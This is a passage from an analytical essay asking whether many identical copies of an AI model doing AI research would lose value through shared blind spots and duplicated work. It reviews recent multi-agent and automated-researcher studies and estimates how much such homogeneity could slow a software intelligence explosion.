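Copies would replace human researchers, so the extra penalty depends on how often people are wrong on the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, depending on the data set. The same calculation for human annotators gave 4.0 to 5.8. On one data set, the models were right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never be unanimously wrong.

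The gap between models and humans appears wider in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. A correlation of 0.2 limits N_eff to 5, while 0.77 limits it to 1.3. However, the human figures come from different questions, which could account for some of the difference, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

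A high N_eff is not always a good sign either, because careless mistakes are independent. A group of distracted people can have a higher N_eff than a group of careful ones, and nine coin tosses would have an N_eff of 9. Researchers at one AI company have read the same papers and worked on the same systems, so their judgements are probably more alike than those of ordinary forecasters. The human advantage in research could therefore be smaller than these comparisons suggest, but it is unlikely to be zero.

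### From short questions to research

Most of the tests on copies used open models with fewer than 10 billion weights. They also used short questions with fixed answers, and the answer format affects how many shared failures a test detects. When Chen had models write out answers to graduate-level science questions, there were 12.7% that no model answered correctly. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions hid many of these shared failures, presumably because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it.

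Computing power matters too. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an entry to a mathematics competition that limited total running time. Increasing a small model's attempts from 8 to 32 lowered its score from 31 to 26, because each attempt had less time. A larger model scored 39.3 with 8 attempts. Giving each attempt a different prompt changed the score by no more than about 2 points. A company with a fixed supply of chips would also have to choose between running more copies and giving each one longer to think.

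Every member of these teams answered the same question, which is their biggest difference from research. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, warn that researchers have mostly tested teams of agents on such questions, and that the results may be misleading for work that takes many steps. They compared teams with single agents on longer tasks, holding the computing budget constant. The best result for teams was an 80.8% improvement over single agents on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and the worst was a 70.0% decline on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another.

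Short factual questions are also a poor substitute for decisions such as which large training run to pay for. A company could test its copies more directly by asking them to predict the results of experiments it has run but not published, and comparing their errors with those of its human researchers.

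## What happens when many copies work on open-ended research?

Copies working on a research problem can differ because they can choose what to try, learn from the results and build on each other's work. Several groups have had teams of copies work on such problems for hours or days, with a test that scores every attempt.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on the AI safety problem of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

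Each of these copies started with its own broad research direction. Wen and colleagues also ran nine copies without directions, and sorted both teams' ideas into eleven families. The undirected copies soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. They improved more slowly than the directed copies and finished with a lower score. The copies could read each other's findings on a forum, so imitation may explain some of this overlap. But a large pool of ideas that the researchers had Claude write in advance also leaned heavily towards self-training, which suggests that the model's own tendencies contributed.

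There was only one team of each kind, so the difference in scores could be due to luck. The directions may also have helped because they were good, rather than because they differed.

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested starting directions with more teams. It put five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each of ten failings of small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each copy proposed training methods, tested each one in about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the scores to a shared leaderboard. The copies proposed 1,601 methods, and for most failings they settled on one type of training. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference training.

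The researchers tested whether different starting points would prevent this by running 21 teams on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with one human idea shared by all five copies, and seven with a different human idea for each copy. The different ideas widened the search at first. These teams' methods were spread across the equivalent of 3.7 equally common families out of eight, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. But the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run all three kinds of team were down to about 1.3 families. Their scores did not differ clearly, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

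This is consistent with the earlier result. In the first study the directions kept the copies' approaches different, but in the second this effect soon ended, so the second study can't show how much lasting variety would have helped. Convergence may also have been sensible, because refining a method that the leaderboard shows to work is often better than trying something else. For two of the failings, the copies switched to a different type of training when it scored higher. On average, teams had reached about 80% of their final score a quarter of the way through the run.

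Another test suggests that the copies' habits sometimes hurt their results. Chen and colleagues ran two teams that could test a method only if another model judged it surprising. For sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23% for a team without this rule. For power seeking, both kinds of team closed 41%. The gain on sycophancy is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, and another team without the rule, which had no internet access, closed 29%. The surprising method also did worse than the usual one in a separate safety audit.

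People may share some of these habits. Anthropic also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. For deception, the best human idea and the copies' best method were both based on training the model to stick to its own honest answers under pressure. A more varied team might have found a similar method in this case.

### What the hundredth copy adds

Neither Anthropic study varied the number of copies enough to show what each one contributed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using 12 tasks that included machine learning, formal mathematics and writing fast code for AI chips. For each task, they ran about 100 separate copies of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, usually for 12 hours each. They also ran ten teams of ten copies that shared a forum. In both cases, only the best result counted.

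Adding separate copies soon brought diminishing returns. Depending on the task, 20 copies achieved 60–94% of the improvement from about 100 copies, and 50 copies achieved 81–100%. From 10 to 20 copies, each additional copy raised the best score by 0.64% on average. The table gives results for the tasks closest to AI research and for one in formal mathematics. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Best of 10 separate copies | Best of 100 separate copies | One team of ten | Best of ten teams of ten |
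|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes in a graph | 69.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Choosing which data to label | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Balancing load across chips | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Fast code for an attention layer | 11.2 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| Formal proofs | 12.2 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |

The best of many unrelated attempts also rises more and more slowly as attempts are added, so these diminishing returns are not necessarily due to homogeneity. If results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.54σ above the mean and the best of 100 is 2.51σ above it, so ten times as many attempts add only 0.97σ.

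On the graph task, σ was 11.8, so the formula predicts that going from 10 to 100 copies would add 11.4 points. The actual increase was 12.4. The statistics of taking the best result are therefore enough to explain the slowdown on this task.

On the attention-layer task, by contrast, the formula predicts an increase of 3.2, but the best score rose by only 0.6 because many copies got stuck just below 12. Eight of the ten teams beat the best of the 100 separate copies, even though every team member had the same weights. The separate copies lacked each other's partial results, so overcoming what looks like a shared blind spot may not have required a different model. A plateau among isolated copies is therefore poor evidence of what the same copies could do together.

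The number of useful copies may also shrink as models become more reliable. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, scored high but varied little between runs, so extra runs added little. On the formal proofs, one copy beat a team of ten copies of the small model. But five copies of GPT-5.6-sol scored 47.9, while eight teams of the small model scored 52.0 for the same total price.

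### When copies share their work

Averaged over the 12 tasks, ten teams of ten scored 27% higher than 100 separate copies. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four of the tasks. Ten teams of ten beat it by 8–30%, and on two of the four it scored below the best of 100 copies that never communicated. The team of 100 also scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks, a decline that no λ above zero could describe.

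The forum records point to imitation as a possible cause. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. When agents mentioned a teammate by name, they agreed more than three times as often as they disagreed. Imitation spreads good solutions through a small team, but it may lead a large one to stop exploring.

Too much information could have had the same effect. A forum for 64 or 100 agents held thousands of posts, and its index listed only the newest and unread ones, whereas smaller teams could see everything. There were also only one or two runs at each of these sizes. On the three tasks used for the comparison, teams of ten with one agent as manager did worse than both teams without a manager and separate agents, partly because workers had to wait for the manager.

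Adding agents to a software project can also bring little benefit. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), adding parallel agents on randomly chosen tasks multiplied the cost several times but raised the final score only slightly. But in *ENPIRE* (2026), where each agent had its own robot to test ideas on, adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a good way to train the robots. The agents copied and combined each other's successful training recipes. Sharing seems to help most when every agent can also test something new.

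### Training a small language model

The task closest to the one in Trammell's proposal is nanochat-autoresearch, in which agents edit a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score is the number of bits per byte the model uses to encode new text, and lower is better. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same total budget either to one agent or to four agents working separately, all using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both arrangements reached an average score of 0.980 over three runs.

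This tie in final scores doesn't show whether three of the four copies were wasted, because each had only a quarter of the budget. If the single agent was still making progress late in its run, the four copies lost nothing by working in parallel and could have finished in a quarter of the time. If the single agent had already stalled by the time it had used a quarter of its budget, the four copies may have made the same progress four times.

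Stalling was common on the other tasks. On a programming-contest problem, four separate agents scored 21% higher than one, but improved by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget. Tan and colleagues traced such stalls to the agents' memory of their own attempts. As that memory grew, the agents made smaller changes and reasoned less before each one.

The researchers then took agents that had stalled on the contest problem and either let them continue or erased everything except the best solution so far. Four separate agents gained 1.9% when they continued and 7.0% when their histories were erased, at about half the cost. A single agent gained 1.6% and 4.5%, respectively. The plateau therefore appeared even without other copies whose work could be duplicated, and the same weights could find further improvements after a fresh start. On nanochat, four agents that shared solutions and periodically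 erased their histories reached 0.961.

The same problem complicates the comparison between more copies and faster ones. In forecasters' models, one researcher working twice as long achieves at least as much as two working side by side. But on the graph task in the study by Wang and colleagues, a copy averaged 52.0 after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve. The better of two separate copies averaged 57.6 after six hours. If a copy stalls after a certain amount of work, a faster copy would stall sooner. Companies would have to fix the stalling before they could get the full benefit of speed.

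Giving agents different assignments can spread them over more of the problem. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents working on nanochat formed three teams, one each for the model's architecture, its training schedule and its optimizer (the method that adjusts the weights). The seven changes they adopted covered different parts of the program, from the starting values of the weights to the final learning rate, though one only corrected the baseline score. This variety shows that agents needn't all pursue the same improvement, but not how many improvements they all missed.

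### Simultaneous proofs

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the same 47-year-old mathematical conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and implies that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain polynomials. The companies worked independently, according to the Czech news report *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026). The proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps, according to a Chinese report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang, 2026).

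The second proof settled nothing the first had left open, though its different steps may be useful elsewhere. The two proofs came from different companies' models, so they are not evidence about copies in particular. They do show that mixing models does not prevent duplication when they all work on the same famous problem.

In July 2026, two teams using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the same result in unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to make coded messages impossible to copy. Both teams had heard the same talk on the subject. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* recounts that they posted their proofs three hours and eighteen minutes apart and that both credited the model with the central idea. But the teams took different approaches, according to The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6*.

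Such coincidences are hard to interpret, because nobody reports the many occasions when two users of a model work on different problems. Rivals also influence each other's timing. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, after hearing rumours that others had solved two famous problems. OpenAI announced its proof 12 hours after another team using AI announced results on closely related problems. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. Shared human sources can therefore lead different models to similar results.

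The Navier–Stokes proof also came from many copies working on one problem. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars, but this one success doesn't show whether 1,000 would have been enough.

### A more decisive experiment

Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger populations of agents work on one problem for a fixed time. Trammell suspects that similarity among the agents matters, and suggests that an Einstein working with a Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins. But an experiment that varies only the number of copies could not test this, because several other causes would also make the results level off.

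The experiment should measure time to a fixed result rather than a score, since forecasters' λ describes how much faster a larger team works. For example, if one copy needs 24 hours to reach a result and ten copies need six, the team is four times as fast. Solving 10^λ = 4 gives a λ of about 0.6. Repeating the measurement with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies would show whether λ stays constant. The copies should restart from their best solution at regular intervals, because otherwise a single copy might stall and never reach the target.

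The table lists comparisons that would help to separate the causes.

| Possible cause of diminishing returns | Comparison | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must run in order | The same team with twice as much time | More time helps much more than more copies |
| Limited computing power | A chip for every copy, or a fixed number of chips for the whole team | Returns fall much faster when the number of chips is fixed |
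| Exhausted ideas | A starting point from which the company already knows of further improvements | Teams stop only after finding most of the known improvements |
| Imitation | Copies that share results, or copies that work separately | Sharing reduces the number of different ideas that a team tests |
| Homogeneity | Copies of one model, or an equally skilled mixed team | The mixed team is faster, and its lead grows with team size |

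The last comparison matters most because the other causes affect both teams. A mixed team waits for the same experiments, shares the same number of chips and has the same possible improvements to find. If it still gets further than the copies, the differences between its members are the likely reason.

Matching the teams' skill is difficult. A mixed team that includes one unusually good model may win for that reason alone. But choosing models that score equally on the test problem would also be a mistake, because it would remove some of the differences that make a mixed team useful. It would be better to match the models' average scores over many research problems, and then compare the teams on new ones.

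A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the average score is 50 and that repeated attempts by one researcher have a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 copies would then score about 75 on a typical problem. Suppose instead that 100 different researchers have the same average skill overall, but that some are better suited to a given problem than others, which adds variation with its own standard deviation of 10. The combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the best of the 100 would score about 85. Matching that score would take roughly 3,000 copies. The copies could still beat the mixed team on a problem that happened to suit them, so the experiment would need many problems.

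Comparing the improvements that each team finds would help distinguish duplication from shared blind spots. If 1,000 copies find everything that 100 mixed agents found, the smaller team of copies was probably losing time to duplicated work. If even 10,000 copies still miss some of those improvements, those are blind spots for teams of that size.

Existing studies have not measured what copies lose relative to a mixed team. Wang and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and the Anthropic researchers built each of their teams from one model. A large AI company could afford to run a comparison with mixed teams. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues spent, running 1,000 copies for 12 hours would cost about $264,000, and running 10,000 would cost about $2.6 million.

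A mixed team of AI models is only a stand-in for the human researchers whom copies would replace. With five available models, a mixed team of 100 would consist of five groups of 20 copies, and models from different companies make many of the same errors. The experiment could therefore underestimate what is lost by replacing people with copies. Anthropic paid the human researchers in its study $150 an hour, so 100 people for 12 hours would cost about $180,000, less than the 1,000 copies. But people would complete far fewer experiments in that time, so the comparison would have to allow for their slower pace.

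## Can coordination and added variety remove the penalty?

A company controls every copy it runs, so it can tell them to do different things. Such instructions can greatly reduce duplication, because the copies only need to know what the others are doing. Shared blind spots are harder to remove, because some member of the team has to know or value something that the rest do not.

The table gives a rough assessment of five remedies.

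| Remedy | Effect on duplication | Effect on shared blind spots | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log and assigned tasks | Large | None, or slightly harmful | Reading and checking |
| Different prompts or personas | Small to moderate | Small | Almost nothing |
| Different accumulated experience | Moderate, unless copies pool all of it | Some, where the cause is missing information | Time, and less sharing |
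| Fine-tuned variants | Probably moderate | Depends on the training | Training, and possibly skill |
| Models from different developers | Moderate | Some, though developers share many | Skill and secrecy |

### What likeness makes easier

Copies should be easier to organise than people. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same weights and the same context (the text a model can read as it works). They can also share code and experiment logs without years of education. If one copy stops halfway through a project, another can take over its files and will probably understand them as the first copy did. When a human researcher resigns, their colleagues lose access to much of what that person knew.

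Identical weights also save computing power. If every copy needs to read a long background file before it starts, one copy can read it, and the company can save that copy's internal state and load it into a thousand others. That state is useless to a model with different weights, so a team of five different models would have to read the file five times.

Copies are also predictable to each other, so one that hands over a task can expect the recipient to interpret the instructions as it would. But both may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way without noticing.

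Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but not to remove the ceiling on that number.

### Dividing up the work

A shared log is the simplest remedy for duplication. Before trying an idea, each copy checks that no other copy has claimed or finished it, then records it in the log. This helps because an idea usually takes much less work to propose than to test. Suppose a proposal takes 1% as much work as a test, and the copies repeat each other as often as in the study by Si and colleagues, where 4,000 proposals contained about 200 different ideas. Writing and testing all 4,000 would take as much work as 4,040 tests, or about 20 for each different idea. If the copies discarded repeats before testing, the total would fall to the equivalent of about 240 tests, or 1.2 for each idea.

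The copies still have to produce the ideas, and this gets harder as the obvious ones run out. On the endless list of increasingly rare ideas described earlier, with a = 2, 10,000 proposals yield 138 different ideas. Finding one more takes about 145 further proposals, which use as many resources as 1.45 tests. After a million proposals, it takes about 1,450, which use as many as 14.5 tests. A log therefore keeps the waste from duplication small in a moderately large team, but in an enormous one repeated proposals use most of the resources.

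The log could also grow too long for every copy to read. If 30,000 copies each wrote a 300-word note every day, they would add 9 million words a day, and they would have to search the log or rely on summaries. Summaries written by copies might leave out a result whose importance no copy recognised. Too much shared information may also be one reason a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

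Assigning tasks avoids much of this reading, because each copy needs to know only about its own part. Companies are already building tools for this. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project. Assignment works best when the parts are obvious in advance, as with a list of bugs or a range of settings to test. Open-ended research doesn't come with such a list, so one of the copies would have to write it.

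### Who writes the list?

A coordinating copy has the same research taste as the copies it directs. It can't assign a direction it never thinks of, and it will rarely assign one it considers unpromising. Central assignment could even make shared blind spots worse. A thousand copies choosing separately would sometimes pick an unlikely project by chance, but a coordinator that always assigns the highest-ranked projects would prevent this.

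The danger depends on how good the shared taste is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. Newer models did not reliably do better than older ones. Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) scored 56%.

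The models clearly shared some of their misjudgements. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same research question. On these pairs, 16 of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored 36% or less, including at least one model from each of the eight developers. If every model had guessed, each would have had about a 12% chance of scoring that low, so about two of the 19 would have done so. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra each got 14 of the 18 wrong, so both must have been wrong on at least 10 of the same pairs. Other researchers agreed with the preferred answers on 82% of these pairs.

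Baig and colleagues trace many of these errors to the models judging how well the research answered the question, although the instructions told both people and models to judge the research itself. Hiding the question raised the 19 models' average score on these pairs from 33% to 47%, which is still no better than guessing. A vote among the models could not have corrected this bias, but people removed most of it with this trivial change once they had found it.

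The models also seem to undervalue novelty. Baig and colleagues had five models from three companies rate which proposal in each pair was more novel. These ratings correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little relation to the models' own preferences, which mostly followed their judgments of importance. A coordinator with these preferences could recognize a novel project and still not assign it to anyone.

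Copies of one model agree even more closely. When Baig and colleagues repeated a question to Fable 5, the probability it gave changed by only 4 percentage points on average. Human researchers who rated proposals alone agreed only 53% of the time about which was better. Some of their disagreements came from mistakes, such as misreading a proposal. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and another 21% from different views about what makes a proposal good. People with such different opinions would spread out over many projects without a coordinator, and some would back projects that the majority had wrongly dismissed.

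The test has weaknesses as a measure of taste. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferred answers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best results. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had used little reasoning and no web search. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but it was the only model to improve in both versions of the test.

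Models are much better at designing experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts using 2.3 times less computing power for experiments (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). With a 2.3-fold advantage, copies could waste about 57% of their experiments on repeats and still keep up with experts who never repeated one.

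*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found the same contrast in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the reverse. It compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. However, the comparison scores proposals by how closely they resemble human work, so a good idea that nobody published would count against a model. This makes it weaker evidence about the quality of the models' experiments than Sherburn's test, which measured results.

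People, rather than a coordinating copy, could choose the research directions. At ten minutes per proposal, a hundred people could judge 4,800 proposals in an eight-hour day. Millions of copies could write far more than that, so people would have to choose broad directions and leave the details to the copies.

The company could also assign some projects by lottery. If it reserved 10% of its experiments for proposals that the coordinator ranked low, it would do a tenth less of its usual work but might discover where the coordinator was wrong. This works only if the company can test whether a project succeeded. A lottery also can't select ideas that no copy has proposed, although the company could generate some of these by combining building blocks at random, as Artiles and colleagues did.

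### Different roles and histories

Telling each copy to play a different expert takes almost no effort. Yang and colleagues tested these personas separately from mixtures of models. In the table, effective channels are their estimate of how many independent lines of reasoning a team supplied.

| Team | Effective channels, science test | Accuracy, science test | Best average accuracy, seven tests |
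|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1.20 | 81.3% | 65.5% |
| Copies with personas | 1.35 | 81.5% | 66.0% |
| Different models | 1.25 | 83.8% | 71.5% |
| Different models with personas | 1.52 | 87.5% | 76.9% |

On the science test, personas made the agents' reasoning more varied than mixing models did, but hardly improved the copies' accuracy. A copy told to be a careful logician may argue in a different style while relying on the same knowledge. Personas helped mixed teams much more, by about 5 points across the seven tests, and it is not clear why.

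A company could also try to give its copies the tastes of real people. Baig and colleagues asked models to predict what a particular researcher would prefer, and in one version gave them examples of researchers' earlier scores and comments. The examples raised GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models often used the examples to form crude rules about things like which techniques a researcher liked. A record of someone's opinions may therefore not be enough to make a copy judge research as that person would.

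Personas and assigned directions should reduce duplication more, because they change where each copy starts, but the effect may not last. Different starting directions kept copies from converging in one of Anthropic's studies, but in the other the benefit disappeared within about 20 methods.

Copies might stay different for longer if each built up its own experience. A copy that had spent a month cleaning training data would know about problems the others had never seen. This could remove a blind spot caused by missing information, but perhaps not one caused by how all the copies interpret information. The experiments described earlier gave mixed results on whether a longer history makes a model's ideas more varied.

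Separate experience also conflicts with the shared log. If every copy reads everything the others have learned, their contexts become alike again, but if they keep their experience private, they will repeat each other's failed experiments. A compromise would be to share results immediately but let small groups develop plans separately. Long histories are also a problem in themselves, since they made the agents studied by Tan and colleagues stall.

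### Different weights

Fine-tuning can change the model itself. Trammell calls the present lack of diversity among copies "a severe limitation", but expects companies to overcome it because artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains. Trammell thinks AI teams should eventually become more cognitively diverse than human ones, given enough investment in fine-tuning and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works.

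It seems plausible in principle that coordination and added variety could remove the penalty. A company could shape its AI researchers more deliberately than any employer could shape its human staff. For example, it could train one variant mainly on physics and another on papers from before 2015, and could reward a third for good proposals that the others did not make.

Today's models are far from varied enough to remove the penalty. Even models that different companies trained separately make many of the same errors, and variants of a single model would presumably share more of them. But those companies were not trying to make their models differ. They used similar text and competed on the same tests, so the similarity of their models is weak evidence about how much variety a company could achieve if it tried. A company could also change some of the training that makes copies alike, such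 as preference training.

It is easy to make variants that differ, since even random damage to the weights would do it, but keeping their judgement good is hard because the company needs a way to score that judgement during training. Quick experiments can provide scores for small projects. For choices between research directions, the company may need human opinions, which are expensive. The researchers in the *TASTE* study spent about 90 hours rating and discussing 135 proposals, which yielded only 92 clear comparisons after filtering, or about one per hour.

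Using models from other developers provides variety without extra training, but it usually means including weaker models. Sherburn estimates that since December 2025, the amount of research that leading models get from a given amount of experimental computing power has doubled about every three months. On that measure, a rival's model that was three months behind would need twice as much computing power to reach the same result. Measured by final scores, performance doubled only every 14.6 months, so the same lag would lower it by only about 13%. A company would also have to reveal its unpublished research to a competitor unless it could download the rival's weights. Mixing developers would not have removed the bias towards answering the question in *TASTE*, because models from all eight developers had it.

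If a company can test every result and use the best one, it can accept somewhat lower average skill in exchange for variety. In the earlier calculation, the best of 100 varied researchers scored about 85 and the best of 100 copies about 75, so the varied researchers could be about 10 points worse on average and still tie. In teams of ten, they could be only about 6 points worse, because a smaller team has fewer chances of an exceptional result. If the company had to follow one researcher's advice without testing it, any loss of average skill would make the expected result worse.

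It might be best to use copies of one model within each team and different models in different teams. Members of a team could still take over each other's work and share saved states, while the company would search more widely. The teams would exchange results through the log, and the company would do the background reading only once for each model.

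## How much would homogeneity slow a software intelligence explosion?

In Forethought's model, software grows at a rate proportional to S^(αλ − β). A constant discount on every copy lowers the initial growth rate but doesn't change the exponent. A lower λ reduces the exponent, and a ceiling on the number of useful copies removes αλ from it. The three penalties would therefore affect an explosion very differently.

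### Three penalties in the same model

If each copy is worth a tenth of an independent researcher, then with the median values of α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the tenfold loss of labour slows progress by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. The returns r stay at 1.2, so the same explosion happens at half the speed. The company regains the lost labour once software has doubled 3.3 times. But the pace takes about twenty doublings to reach the level where it would have started without the discount, because each improvement also makes the next one harder to find.

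If λ falls to 0.4 instead, r falls to 0.5 × 0.4/0.25 = 0.8, and progress slows down over time. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is λ = β/α = 0.5, and the change around it is gradual. Each doubling of software takes 0.97 times as long as the one before when λ is 0.6, and 1.04 times as long when λ is 0.4.

The ceiling slows progress much more. If extra copies add nothing, and better software helps only by allowing more copies, research input stays constant. The law of motion becomes Ṡ = constant × S^(1−β), so S^β rises by the same amount every month. Over a long period, S grows as t^(1/β) = t^4. Software still improves without limit, but each doubling takes about 1.19 (2^0.25) times as long as the last.

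The table shows how long software would take to double 10 and 24 times. Forethought assumes that software doubled every three months before automation, and its median estimate is that full automation makes progress eight times as fast at first, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. At the old pace, 24 doublings would have taken six years. Forethought counts them as three years of overall AI progress, because growth in computing power used to supply half of that progress.

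| Penalty | r | 10 doublings | 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the human λ of 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 6.2 months |
| Each copy worth a tenth | 1.2 | 6.4 months | 12.4 months |
| λ of 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Extra copies add nothing | 0 | 9.2 months | 10.4 years |

Over ten doublings, the discount causes more delay than the lower λ, even though only the lower λ stops progress from accelerating. By 24 doublings, the lower λ causes more delay. Whether r is above 1 matters a lot for the model's distant future but rather little for its first few months.

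The row for λ = 0.4 applies the lower exponent only to copies added after automation. In Forethought's example, automation multiplies the number of researchers by 30. If λ = 0.4 also applied to that increase, it would speed up progress by a factor of 2.0 instead of 2.8, and the two times in the row would rise to about 6 and 19 months.

These figures also hold r constant, but in Forethought's simulations r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. The median distance to the limits is 11 years of progress at recent rates, so with the median values, acceleration ends after a little under two years' worth of progress, even if copies are as varied as people. Homogeneity would shorten this already brief phase.

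### How much room r leaves

If r is the value for human researchers with a λ of 0.6, acceleration ends when the λ of copies falls to 0.6/r. This threshold is 0.5 at r = 1.2, 0.25 at r = 2.4, and about 0.17 at r = 3.6, the top of Forethought's range. At the bottom of the range, where r is 0.4, progress slows down however different the copies are.

A tenfold error in the value of a copy may therefore matter less than a modest error in r. Forethought started with the computer-vision figure of 1.4, doubled it because better training also makes models more capable, and then raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training. It then lowered the result to account for fixed hardware, scarcer experiments and returns that worsen as software improves. Several of these adjustments are larger than the drop from 1.2 to 0.8 that a λ of 0.4 causes.

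### Human researchers already duplicate work

Estimates of r come from human research, so they already include whatever human researchers lost by repeating each other's work. The first correction to these calculations is therefore to adjust r only for the difference between what copies and humans lose this way.

In the illustrative comparison of copies with human staff, a team of N humans lost a factor of N^0.05 to duplication, and a team of very similar copies lost a factor of N^0.35. The human λ of 0.6 already includes the loss of 0.05, so the copies' λ is lower by 0.30, which gives an r of 0.6. Subtracting the full 0.35 would count the human loss twice and give a λ of 0.25 and an r of 0.5. If copies also avoid the 0.15 that human teams lose to weaker recruits, their λ is 0.45 and r is 0.9, so the explosion still fails to accelerate, but by a much smaller margin.

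The human λ matters too, because the same amount of extra duplication lowers r more if people already gain little from working in parallel. An r of 1.2 is compatible with a human λ of either 0.6 or 0.3. Suppose that copies lose an extra factor of N^0.1 to duplication. If the human λ is 0.6, theirs is 0.5 and r falls to 1.0. If the human λ is 0.3, theirs is 0.2 and r falls to 0.8.

Forethought's simulations do not test the effect of homogeneity among copies. Forethought draws r and the combined exponent p = αλ separately, on the grounds that the best evidence is about r. Lowering p while leaving r unchanged assumes that human researchers also had a low λ, and that ideas get harder to find more slowly than the median values imply. Halving p from 0.3 to 0.15 in this way makes the acceleration gentler but does not end it. Representing homogeneity among copies would require lowering r and p in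 the same proportion.

A 2023 dispute over Davidson's earlier takeoff model involved a similar problem. A critic changed only λ, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1, and found that this delayed full automation by five years on the model's best-guess settings. A reader replied that the delay was two years on the aggressive settings and three on the reader's own preferred ones. The critic accepted this but kept to the best-guess settings to isolate one variable, and added that conservative settings would produce a longer delay. The reader had not realised before how sensitive the model was to the penalty.

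Part of the disagreement comes from the starting dates. With λ at 0.7, the model reached full automation in 2027 on the aggressive settings and in 2040 on the best-guess ones, so delays had far more time to accumulate in the best-guess forecast. Two to five years is a small delay for such a drastic change, but Davidson's model also included growing investment in computing power and research on better chips, so AI could keep improving when software research slowed.

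The test provides little evidence about homogeneity, because it changed the exponent for every researcher in the model, including humans. A penalty that applied only to copies would have delayed full automation by less, since people do much of the research until then, and would have had its main effect afterwards.

### Smarter copies instead of more copies

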